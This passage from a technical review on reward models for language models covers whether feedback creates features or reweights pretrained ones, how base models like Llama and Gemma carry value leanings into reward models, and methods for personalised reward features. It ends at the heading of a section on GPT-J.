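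SARM did well against ordinary reward models on RewardBench 2, where most items require the model to rank a correct answer above three incorrect ones. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model keeps only 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong ordinary reward model, scored 71.8, and an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 72.2. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2. The ordinary models' scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, and their developers used various base models and training data, so the 1.8-point lead over Skywork-Llama-8B doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary.

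Zhang and colleagues froze SARM's dictionary when they trained on comparisons, but they trained all the layers below it. Feedback could therefore change the hidden states that enter the dictionary, and with them the kinds of answer that activate each feature. For this reason, SARM's success is not evidence that learning the weights on features is enough. They named the features only after this training, by giving GPT-4o passages that activated them, so the names describe what activates the features after the layers have changed. Some names are also rather loose. For example, one feature that GPT-4o linked to ethics and privacy was active on a stock closing line inviting further questions.

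An ablation suggests that the trained layers contributed a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained dictionary with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The pretrained features clearly helped, but the reward model without them still scored higher than ArmoRM (66.5), an ordinary-sized model that combines scores for several named attributes.

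*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a test of weights alone, because it freezes the whole backbone. It first uses preference labels to select features. For every dictionary entry, it calculates how often the entry is active on preferred answers and how often on rejected ones, then keeps the 128 entries most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For example, an entry active on 40% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones would probably be kept because of the 30-point difference, whereas an entry active on 60% of both would be dropped. Each selected entry corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and the method measures how far an answer's hidden state extends along each of these 256 directions. A small network with 512 hidden units turns the measurements into a score.

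Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models for truthfulness, safety and resistance to adversarial prompts, each on about 1,000 labelled pairs. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the backbone, SparseRM predicted truthfulness preferences more accurately than any of the fine-tuned reward models in the comparison, including GRM, and was more accurate than most of them on the other two tasks. SparseRM had less than 1% as many trained parameters as the fine-tuned models.

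The dictionary itself explains little of this success, as the accuracy of the same method with different inputs shows.

| Input to the reward head | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| The activations of the selected entries | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

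Even random directions were within three points of the selected ones, so the information must be spread widely through the hidden state. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter new training data for a chatbot, the chatbot did slightly better, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, with the selected directions than with the whole hidden state. Liu and colleagues think the selected directions are less sensitive to differences between the original pairs and the chatbot's own answers.

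SparseRM shows that weights on frozen features can be enough when the task is narrow and labels are few. Yang and colleagues' frozen model did worse than their trained one on held-out pairs even with 8,000 examples, but their dataset, Unified-Feedback, mixes many kinds of preference. Developers also take particular care to train chatbots to be safe and truthful before anyone builds reward models from them.

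### New features, clearer features and earlier feedback

When training the backbone makes a reward model more accurate, it may only have made existing features easier to use. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.1 for accurate answers and 0 for others, while thousands of other entries vary much more. To add 2 to the reward of accurate answers, the head needs a weight of 20 on this entry, which it may never reach with limited data or a short training run. If training the backbone multiplies the entry by 10, a weight of 2 is enough. The reward model now uses this feature and its scores improve, but the feature was already readable before the backbone was trained.

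Yao and colleagues provide evidence that a frozen model with little data loses some accuracy because the head has too many features to choose from. They trained the head on a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. With a frozen Llama-3.2-1B backbone, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%, and on one dataset the head used only 4.5% to 7.5% of the 2,048 features. When they trained the whole model, the same penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%. Having too many features could account for much of the 3.9-point gap that Yang and colleagues found with 8,000 pairs.

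It can't easily account for the 8.3-point gap with 400,000 pairs, because that is ample data for fitting a head and the frozen model's accuracy had not changed since 40,000. The trained model must have been using something that the frozen model's head could not extract from the last hidden state. This could be a new feature, or it could be information that was already present in an earlier layer or at an earlier word in the answer, and that training moved to where the head reads. The second explanation is quite plausible, since reading a lower layer of Qwen3-VL helped.

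*ProbeRM* fits the same probes to the backbone before and after training on comparisons, but it can't settle the question either. The probes were fitted to only 18,800 answers, with 30,720 inputs for the smaller model and 49,152 for the larger. With more inputs than examples, a clearer representation would improve the probes even if it contained no new information.

A more decisive test would predict the trained reward model's scores from the original backbone's hidden states at every layer. This needs no human labels, so researchers could use millions of answers and avoid the problem of limited data. A large, persistent error in a linear prediction would mean that training had done more than reweight readable features.

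The other difficulty is that a frozen backbone already reflects human feedback. Gemma-2B-it, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL Instruct and the Llama models in the anchoring study had all been through instruction tuning, which commonly includes training on preferences. The Qwen3 model that *ProbeRM* calls "original" is also a chat model. Freezing such a backbone prevents only the latest round of feedback from changing its features. For example, Google's safety training may have created or strengthened the safety features that SparseRM uses from Gemma-2-9B-it.

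There is some evidence that the features predate instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues had no dictionary for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, but one made for the version before instruction tuning still worked. This is weak evidence, because random directions worked nearly as well on the larger model. Razin and colleagues' result for base models, described earlier, is better evidence, though only for the simple distinction between agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. Yao and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, but they designed their experiments to test the penalty, not the effect of freezing.

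The two problems bias the comparison in opposite directions. If training only makes existing features clearer, the gain from unfreezing overstates feedback's role in creating features. If earlier feedback has already shaped the backbone, the frozen model's score overstates what pretraining achieved by itself. Repeating Yang and colleagues' experiment on a model before and after its instruction tuning would help measure the second bias. A larger gap between frozen and trained backbones before tuning would suggest that instruction tuning had supplied some of the missing features, but it would not show that preferences had supplied them, because instruction tuning also includes written examples of good answers.

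## Same feedback, different pretrained model

Researchers can also vary the base model, which the experiments on frozen and trained backbones keep fixed. If two reward models with different base models learn from the same comparisons under the same settings and still score answers differently, the difference must come from the base models or from chance. Christian and colleagues ran this experiment in their 2026 study, mainly with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, and found lasting differences in the values the reward models favoured.

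### Scoring every one-word answer

The method comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of a word. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including emoji and fragments of computer code. This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, whereas sampling answers from a chatbot might miss them.

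The team searched ten public reward models that ranked high on the RewardBench leaderboard. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, starting one from a Gemma model and the other from a Llama model. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom".

The statistical evidence in the 2025 paper was weaker than this example suggests. Sharing a base model explained, on its own, about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Closeness on the leaderboard explained far more, and once the analysis included it, the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. Three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five and all the Llama-based ones were lower, so a comparison of these ten existing models could not separate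 the two explanations.

The 2025 paper also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for a "worst thing" version. They suspect the effect comes from pretraining, where a language model learns how often each word occurs.

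### Agency and communion in public reward models

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured the difference with word lists from psychology. The Big Two dictionary codes words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and for communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "friends"). It lists stems such as "achiev", and the researchers completed them by hand because automatic completion made mistakes such as "winter" for "win".

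They also wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half used every combination of three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. For each reward model and version, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The effects were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the values are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with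 50% if there were no difference.

The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a chatbot is trained to maximise the score. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was negative. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing in the world also ranked them higher as the worst, which looks more like a tendency to score certain words highly than an evaluation of values.

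The audit cannot show that the base models caused these differences, because the reward models also differed in size and their developers used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same leaning before reward training

If reward models inherit the leaning, the language models they start from should have it too. Christian and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model assigned to them as the answer. For the positive questions, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. The pattern again reversed for the negative questions.

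The difference appeared in the instruction-tuned models and was only somewhat weaker in the versions before instruction tuning. It was therefore present before Meta and Google tuned their models on human feedback.

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward while penalising departures from the starting model. The ideal result gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

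π₁(y | x) × exp( β r(x, y) )

where π₁ is the starting model, r is the reward, and a larger β allows larger departures. If π₂ is the model after training, we can solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives an implicit reward, meaning the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

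The raw log ratio tends to be highest for nonsense. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.05. The log ratio is ln 8, or about 2.1. A scrap of code with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁴ has a log ratio of about 11.5, although neither model would give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.47 and the scrap of code about 0.000000006. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". By this measure, those ten words changed the most.

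When applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the method ranked "Freedom" first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (up to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (up to 27 billion), and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time.

The gap generally grew with model size. This may be partly because larger models concentrate their probability on a single answer, and the measure gives more weight to probable answers.

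These probabilities come from the text-prediction head, which a standard reward model discards, so a reward model could inherit the leaning only through the hidden states. The match between the language models and the public reward models is good evidence of a common source, but it does not show how much of the leaning would remain after more feedback.

### Training on identical comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and the other from that of Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, LoRA with a rank of 32, and two passes through the data. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and four other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons in Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a copy of each Skywork model every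 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each copy.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy. It narrowed over the next three and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but didn't close. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The Skywork comparisons therefore affected how the models ranked these values, not just how they scored style or correctness.

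Training on more data reduced the final gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. About 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate the gap between Gemma and Llama. That figure is rough, because only one pair of models was trained on more than 77,000 comparisons, and the search during and after training used a single question.

The initial preference was more persistent with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model remained at every amount of data, and during training on Skywork the gap did not narrow and may have widened. If feedback only weakened a starting preference, the same feedback should have brought the two models closer together. The base model must therefore also affect what a reward model learns from each comparison.

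The public Gemma- and Llama-based models that Yang and colleagues trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a marked gap. But their training included the loss that keeps the hidden states useful for predicting text, which may have helped to preserve the leaning. We have no matching pair trained on the same data with an ordinary loss, so we can't tell whether the gap depends on the text-prediction loss.

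### Chatbots trained with feedback

A similar pattern appears in policies, the models that developers train with feedback to write answers. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a politeness test from psychology. In the test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and coming across in a particular way.

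The experiment covered eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two algorithms. PPO trains the policy on a reward model's scores, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, the dataset that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than the one that emphasised following instructions. But the Qwen models continued to give more weight to information than the Llama models did, and the two families' profiles did not converge.

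One exception was the estimated balance between information and kindness that a model projects, where 1 means only information. With PPO, this balance ended near 0.7 for both base models and both datasets, whereas with DPO the Qwen models ended near 1. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain why they ended near the same value.

Murthy and colleagues trained on feedback for only one pass, which may explain part of the persistence they found, but persistence can also occur after longer training without LoRA. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained every parameter of its models for three passes through the same two kinds of feedback data, using PPO, DPO and a third algorithm. With all three algorithms, the models' stances on topics such as abortion hardly changed from those they had learned in earlier fine-tuning on written examples.

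In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled each model's starting political leaning by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers that matched either Democratic or Republican majorities, in proportions from 0% to 100%. They then trained each copy again on a new mixture. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of written answers removed the leaning, whatever its strength. DPO on a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged, and a copy with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

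DPO's loss helps explain this result. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but its reward for an answer is a constant times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its starting probability. If raters split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, which means both probabilities have changed by the same factor. An answer that started out more likely than the other therefore stays more likely, by the same ratio.

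An ordinary reward model has no such reference to its starting point. Its score enters the loss directly, so evenly split preferences between "freedom" and "love" would push the two scores together, whatever the base model. The policy studies show that a leaning can survive feedback, but this is partly due to how developers train policies. When a reward model keeps a leaning, it is more likely because few of its comparisons were relevant to it.

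Post-training may also be able to outweigh the base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared how chat models valued 15 outcomes. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B started from the same pretrained weights, but their valuations correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of three unrelated models. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1% of the time, and its valuations did not correlate strongly with any other model's, so its low correlation with Llama may be mostly noise.

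### An inherited leaning or an inherited feature set

Base models could produce these differences in two ways. One base model might represent a feature that another does not, and a reward model's score cannot easily depend on a feature its base model lacks. Or both base models might represent the same features, but training on identical comparisons might lead to different weights on them. With a frozen backbone, more comparisons could correct only the difference in weights.

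The results for agency and communion fit a leaning much better than a missing feature. In the 2025 search, the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first, with a score of 3.36, gave "LOVE" 3.25, and only three forms of "freedom" scored higher. The average token scored −6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so both words were more than six standard deviations above average. A model that could not represent love as a good thing would not have produced these scores. The Llama-based model in the controlled experiment also learned to rank "families" higher, so its scores could evidently respond to words about relationships.

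A leaning can arise even though the reward head is new and has no learned preferences. Razin and colleagues' formula shows that training on a comparison also raises the scores of answers whose hidden states are similar to the chosen answer's. Suppose raters prefer a clear, encouraging answer to a vague one. If one base model represents "freedom" as more similar to the encouraging answer, and another represents "love" as more similar, the same comparison will favour "freedom" in the first reward model and "love" in the second. The base models' parameters at the start of training are enough to explain this difference, even if neither model lacks any feature.

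However, the study had little chance of finding a missing feature. Any large language model represents common words like "love" and "success", so a search over such words compares the weights on features that all the models have. Other features, such as whether a long proof is valid or whether advice suits the person who asked for it, might be readable in one base model but not in another. The results for agency and communion are no evidence against such differences.

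One-word answers also don't show how far the leaning extends. A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" may not prefer advice to take a job abroad over advice to stay near one's family. Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. But its searches for two- and three-token answers used a single Gemma-based model, so they did not test whether Llama and Gemma differ on longer answers. Many of the best answers it found were also ungrammatical, unlike the answers in ordinary preference data.

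There is a little evidence from complete answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. This suggests that base models affect judgements of ordinary text, though the cause could be familiar style rather than values.

The controlled experiment also covered only reward models of 2 or 3 billion parameters. The leaning appeared in much larger language models, but nobody has shown how many comparisons a larger reward model would need to lose it. LoRA may have preserved some of the gap by restricting how far the backbone could change, and training every parameter on the same data would test this. There seems to be no direct replication. The published results include one trained model for each combination of base model and dataset size, so it is unclear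 how much the gap would vary between runs.

To test the leaning more directly, researchers could write pairs of equally helpful, full-length answers, one favouring independence and the other relationships. They would mark each kind as preferred in half the pairs and add the pairs to the training data for both base models. If a few hundred pairs closed the gap on new questions, the gap had come from the base models because the earlier comparisons did not address this choice. If the gap survived thousands of pairs, the explanation would have to lie deeper in the pretrained representation. Repeating the test with frozen backbones would then show whether new weights on the existing features could close the gap.

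## Feedback from many people: shared features and personal weights

Most reward models learn from pooled comparisons that don't record who made each choice. If the data do identify each person, engineers can use the feedback to train features that everyone shares, and then fit separate weights for each person. By the earlier rank argument, such data also provide more information about people's features than pooled choices do.

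### Features from a group, weights from one person

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues call this design a reward-feature model. The reward for person h is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

A group of raters supplies comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. Gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss then adjusts the feature map φ and every rater's weights together. When a new person arrives, engineers freeze φ and fit only that person's weights to a few of their choices. Fitting these weights is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

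Barreto and colleagues tested the design on UltraFeedback, using about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They simulated the raters to control how much the raters disagreed. Thirteen short programs measured properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of vowels or adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked every property with equal strength and always chose the answer with the higher total. Sixty raters, each with a 70% chance of liking any property, labelled the training pairs. The reward model started from Gemma 1.1 2B, used 32 outputs as its features, and never received the 13 measurements.

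The table shows how well the model predicted the choices of 500 new simulated users. An ordinary reward model, trained on the pooled choices without rater numbers, scored 62.6%.

| Choices supplied by each new user | Accuracy on other pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

With five choices or fewer, personal weights did worse than no personalisation, because so few choices are consistent with many different combinations of likes and dislikes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation, as a single value with no measure of uncertainty.

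### Why refitting the last layer did not help

Barreto and colleagues froze everything below the pooled model's last layer and refitted that layer for each new user, using ten of that user's choices. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without adaptation and far below the reward-feature model's 70.5%. They suggest that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how people differ.

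A plausible explanation is that the pooled model needs only the sum of the 13 properties. If 70% of raters like a property and 30% dislike it, its average weight is 0.4. Every property has this same average weight, so the model's loss doesn't favor representing them separately. If differences in the properties were independent and equally variable, the best possible shared reward would agree with a user on roughly 64% of pairs. The pooled model agreed on 62.6%, so it had apparently learned nearly everything that a single reward could.

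But the refit may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the features. It had to set 1,024 weights from ten choices, while the reward-feature model had to set only 32. Both used a very low learning rate (0.00001) and about 384 updates per user. The paper describes the refit as fine-tuning, which suggests that it began from the pooled weights. If so, those weights may hardly have moved, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed.

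Another result in the same study suggests that distinguishing between raters during training is not enough if the model has too many parameters left to learn afterwards. Barreto and colleagues took a backbone whose training had distinguished between raters, froze it, and fitted a small non-linear network on top together with the new users' weights. Two versions of this model scored 55.4% and 52.4% with ten choices per user, and only 57.1% and 56.2% with 100.

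Bose and colleagues provide stronger evidence that pooled features contain the necessary information. They froze 4,096 features from a public reward model, then used comparisons labelled with the person who made them to train a linear map from these features to between 2 and 50 shared directions. A new person's reward is still a weighted sum of the frozen features, so a refitted last layer could have expressed it. The table gives accuracy on people whose comparisons were not used to train the map.

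| Data | Choices from each new person | One shared head (%) | Personal weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, real raters | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM, real chatbot users | About 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The frozen features already contained information about individual differences, even though their reward model had not been trained to tell people apart. The rater labels helped find the few directions that mattered. This is consistent with a weaker version of Barreto and colleagues' conclusion, that recording who made each choice makes it much easier to learn a new person's weights from little data. To test the stronger version, researchers could apply Bose and colleagues' method to the pooled Gemma model and the same 13 properties. If this method also reached about 70%, the pooled features would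 have been good enough. Repeating the test on Gemma before any reward training would show whether pooled training had removed information from pretraining.

### Directions without rater labels

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find useful directions without knowing who made each choice. For about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen answer's. They then use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. They keep the backbone frozen and use each direction as a reward head.

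Some of the directions matched recognisable qualities. In a reward model based on Gemma-2B, one direction picked the more humorous answer in 96.4% of test pairs, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on the same comparisons. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 directions after seeing the test results, which inflates the figure. But on the roughly 80 pairs in that category, the best of 100 random guessers would score only about 64%, so chance can't explain the result.

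Preference labels have little effect on these directions. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns a difference z into −z, and both contribute equally to the matrix of squares and products from which the analysis finds its directions. The labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. The directions therefore mainly reflect how the answers differ in the backbone's representation. A few feedback examples then determine how much weight each direction gets.

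To test this last step, Luo and colleagues used five examples for each of five qualities, including humour, storytelling and scientific rigour. They compared their 100 directions with 100 random ones, which they generated in two ways for the reward models.

| Frozen backbone | One trained head (%) | Random directions (%) | Principal components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Gemma-2B | 71.4 | 77.1 and 84.8 | 90.0 |
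| Reward model based on Llama-3-8B | 84.4 | 82.3 and 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

Even random directions often beat the trained head, so part of the gain came from choosing new weights for each quality. The method also worked on a chat model that had not been trained as a reward model. These features could therefore support several preferences without further feature learning, though the "users" were all benchmark categories rather than individual people.

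### More raters or more choices from each

Shared features can only be expected to suit a new person if the raters who trained them were varied enough. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across the whole population. For m raters with n comparisons each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

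(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm (V_within / n + V_between) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies among people. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks only the V_within term, so with a fixed number of raters, the bound approaches a positive constant as the number of comparisons per rater grows.

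For example, let V_within be 0.04, V_between 0.01 and δ 0.05, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Sixty raters with ten comparisons each give a bound of about 0.067. Unlimited comparisons from the same 60 raters lower it only to 0.061. Spreading the original 600 comparisons over 600 raters lowers it to 0.027.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one. But that would be a poor way to train shared features, because one choice per person can't show which preferences tend to go together. The bound also applies only to a model chosen in advance. A second bound, for the model that training selects, depends on the numbers of raters and comparisons in the same way but adds a term for the range of models considered.

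In the experiments, accuracy on new users rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100. Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion, to keep the number of examples per rater about the same. The result fits the theory, but the improvement could have come from more raters, more training, or both.

### Other ways to adapt to a person

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently proposed the same combination of shared features and personal weights, and focused on making it practical. Learning features and weights together can give very different results from one run to the next, so they start from a low-rank factorisation of the table of raters' choices and penalise large personal weights. For a new user, they choose each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Fifteen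 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitting of weights with an encoder, a network that reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that describes the person. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training requires groups of comparisons from the same annotator, but it doesn't require identifying that annotator across groups. Because the reward need not be linear in z, a person's choices can change how the model combines its features as well as how much each one counts.

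Tests of this extra flexibility have given mixed results. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, Poddar and colleagues' method matched personal weights after a user had given five answers but scored 5 points lower after 20. On a benchmark with four simulated raters, Barreto and colleagues' model scored 61.6% and Poddar and colleagues' scored 61.5%. Both models were trained on data from those raters, so this comparison does not show how well either method handles new people.

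A third approach changes the network's own parameters as it reads a person's past choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, first studied reward models that receive those choices as part of the prompt. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed, although the new labels described someone with the opposite tastes. Their own method updates a weight matrix W inside the network once for each past comparison:

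W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is the list of activations that enter the matrix at an answer's last token, and v is a direction derived from the reward head. The model then scores new answers with the updated matrix. After this change, swapping the labels altered 78% of initially correct predictions. On one benchmark of simulated users, accuracy with a small Qwen model was 75.4%, compared with 53.3% with past choices in the prompt and 49.9% for a pooled reward model.

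This may look like feedback reshaping features for each person, but in the simplified one-layer network that Wang and colleagues analyse, it amounts to personal weights. All the updates share the direction v, so together they change a new answer's score by a constant times

k_new · Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected)

The sum is a list of personal weights, and everyone shares the feature map k. As in Razin and colleagues' formula, an answer's reward rises if it resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones. The full method updates matrices in several layers, so later layers can transform the changes in ways that reweighting the original features would not reproduce.

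### Simulated raters and real people

Much of this evidence comes from programs standing in for people, as the table shows.

| Work | Source of the shared features | Test of personal adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated raters, or other reward models acting as raters | More of the same |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Language models playing users | Simulated users and 28 volunteers |
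| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users in one dataset, people in two | New users of the same kinds |
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users |
| Luo and colleagues | Pooled comparisons by people and GPT-4 | Benchmark categories |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users |

Simulated raters can make personalisation look easier than it is. Barreto and colleagues' raters never made mistakes, and their preferences were exact weighted sums, the form the model assumes. Real people may change their minds or care about something only in certain contexts. Other experiments avoided the built-in weighted sum by using other reward models as raters. With 50 choices for adaptation, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the pooled model and the refitted last layer in most cases. But the reward models used as raters had learned from pooled human choices, and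 Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three of these raters disagreed with the majority.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' study, volunteers each made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), so features learned from simulated users were useful for real people. But some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked. Comparing each volunteer's answers with answers personalised for someone else would show how much came from the personal weights.

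Bose and colleagues' ten-point gain on PRISM is the most striking result with real people, but it conflicts with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal weights did not reliably improve prediction on that dataset. Four choices are very few for learning a person's priorities. If giving every new person the same average weights produced a similar gain, most of the gain would not come from personalization.

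In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of PRISM's participants two years later. They had fine-tuned two chatbots on the original preferences. One learned from everyone's choices together, and the other also learned a personal mixture of shared components for each participant. In blind conversations, participants preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to the untuned one and to one personalised through its prompt, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. These were chatbots rather than reward models, and tastes may have changed in two years, so personal reward models could still offer more. When GPT-4o simulated the same participants, it recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

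Better data from real people would help settle how many shared features it takes to represent their preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues note that most datasets don't have several people judging the same pair of answers, so the shared features are poorly determined. PRISM lacks this overlap too, so they used language models to supply the missing judgements.

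## Looking inside trained reward models

Researchers can also examine a reward model's hidden states directly, using probes and sparse autoencoders, instead of inferring its features from its scores.

### Reading a feature and removing it

A probe on a reward model usually takes as input the hidden state that the head uses to compute the score. Even so, the score may not depend on a feature the probe can detect. Suppose the hidden state has one entry for accuracy and one for formality, and the head's weights on them are 2 and 0. A probe can detect formality perfectly, but making an answer more formal doesn't change its score.

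A sparse autoencoder uses its dictionary of features to approximate a hidden state h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, d_j is the fixed direction of feature j, and the activation f_j measures how strongly that feature is present.

To test whether the score depends on feature j, researchers subtract f_j d_j from the hidden state, run the remaining layers and see how the score changes. If the hidden state goes straight into a linear head with weights w, removing the feature changes the score by exactly −f_j (w · d_j). With f_j = 3 and w · d_j = −0.5, the score rises by 1.5. If the feature is in an earlier layer, they have to run the rest of the network, because later layers may transform the feature or make up for its absence. The dictionary reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, and whatever it misses can still affect the score.

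### A preference model built on GPT-J

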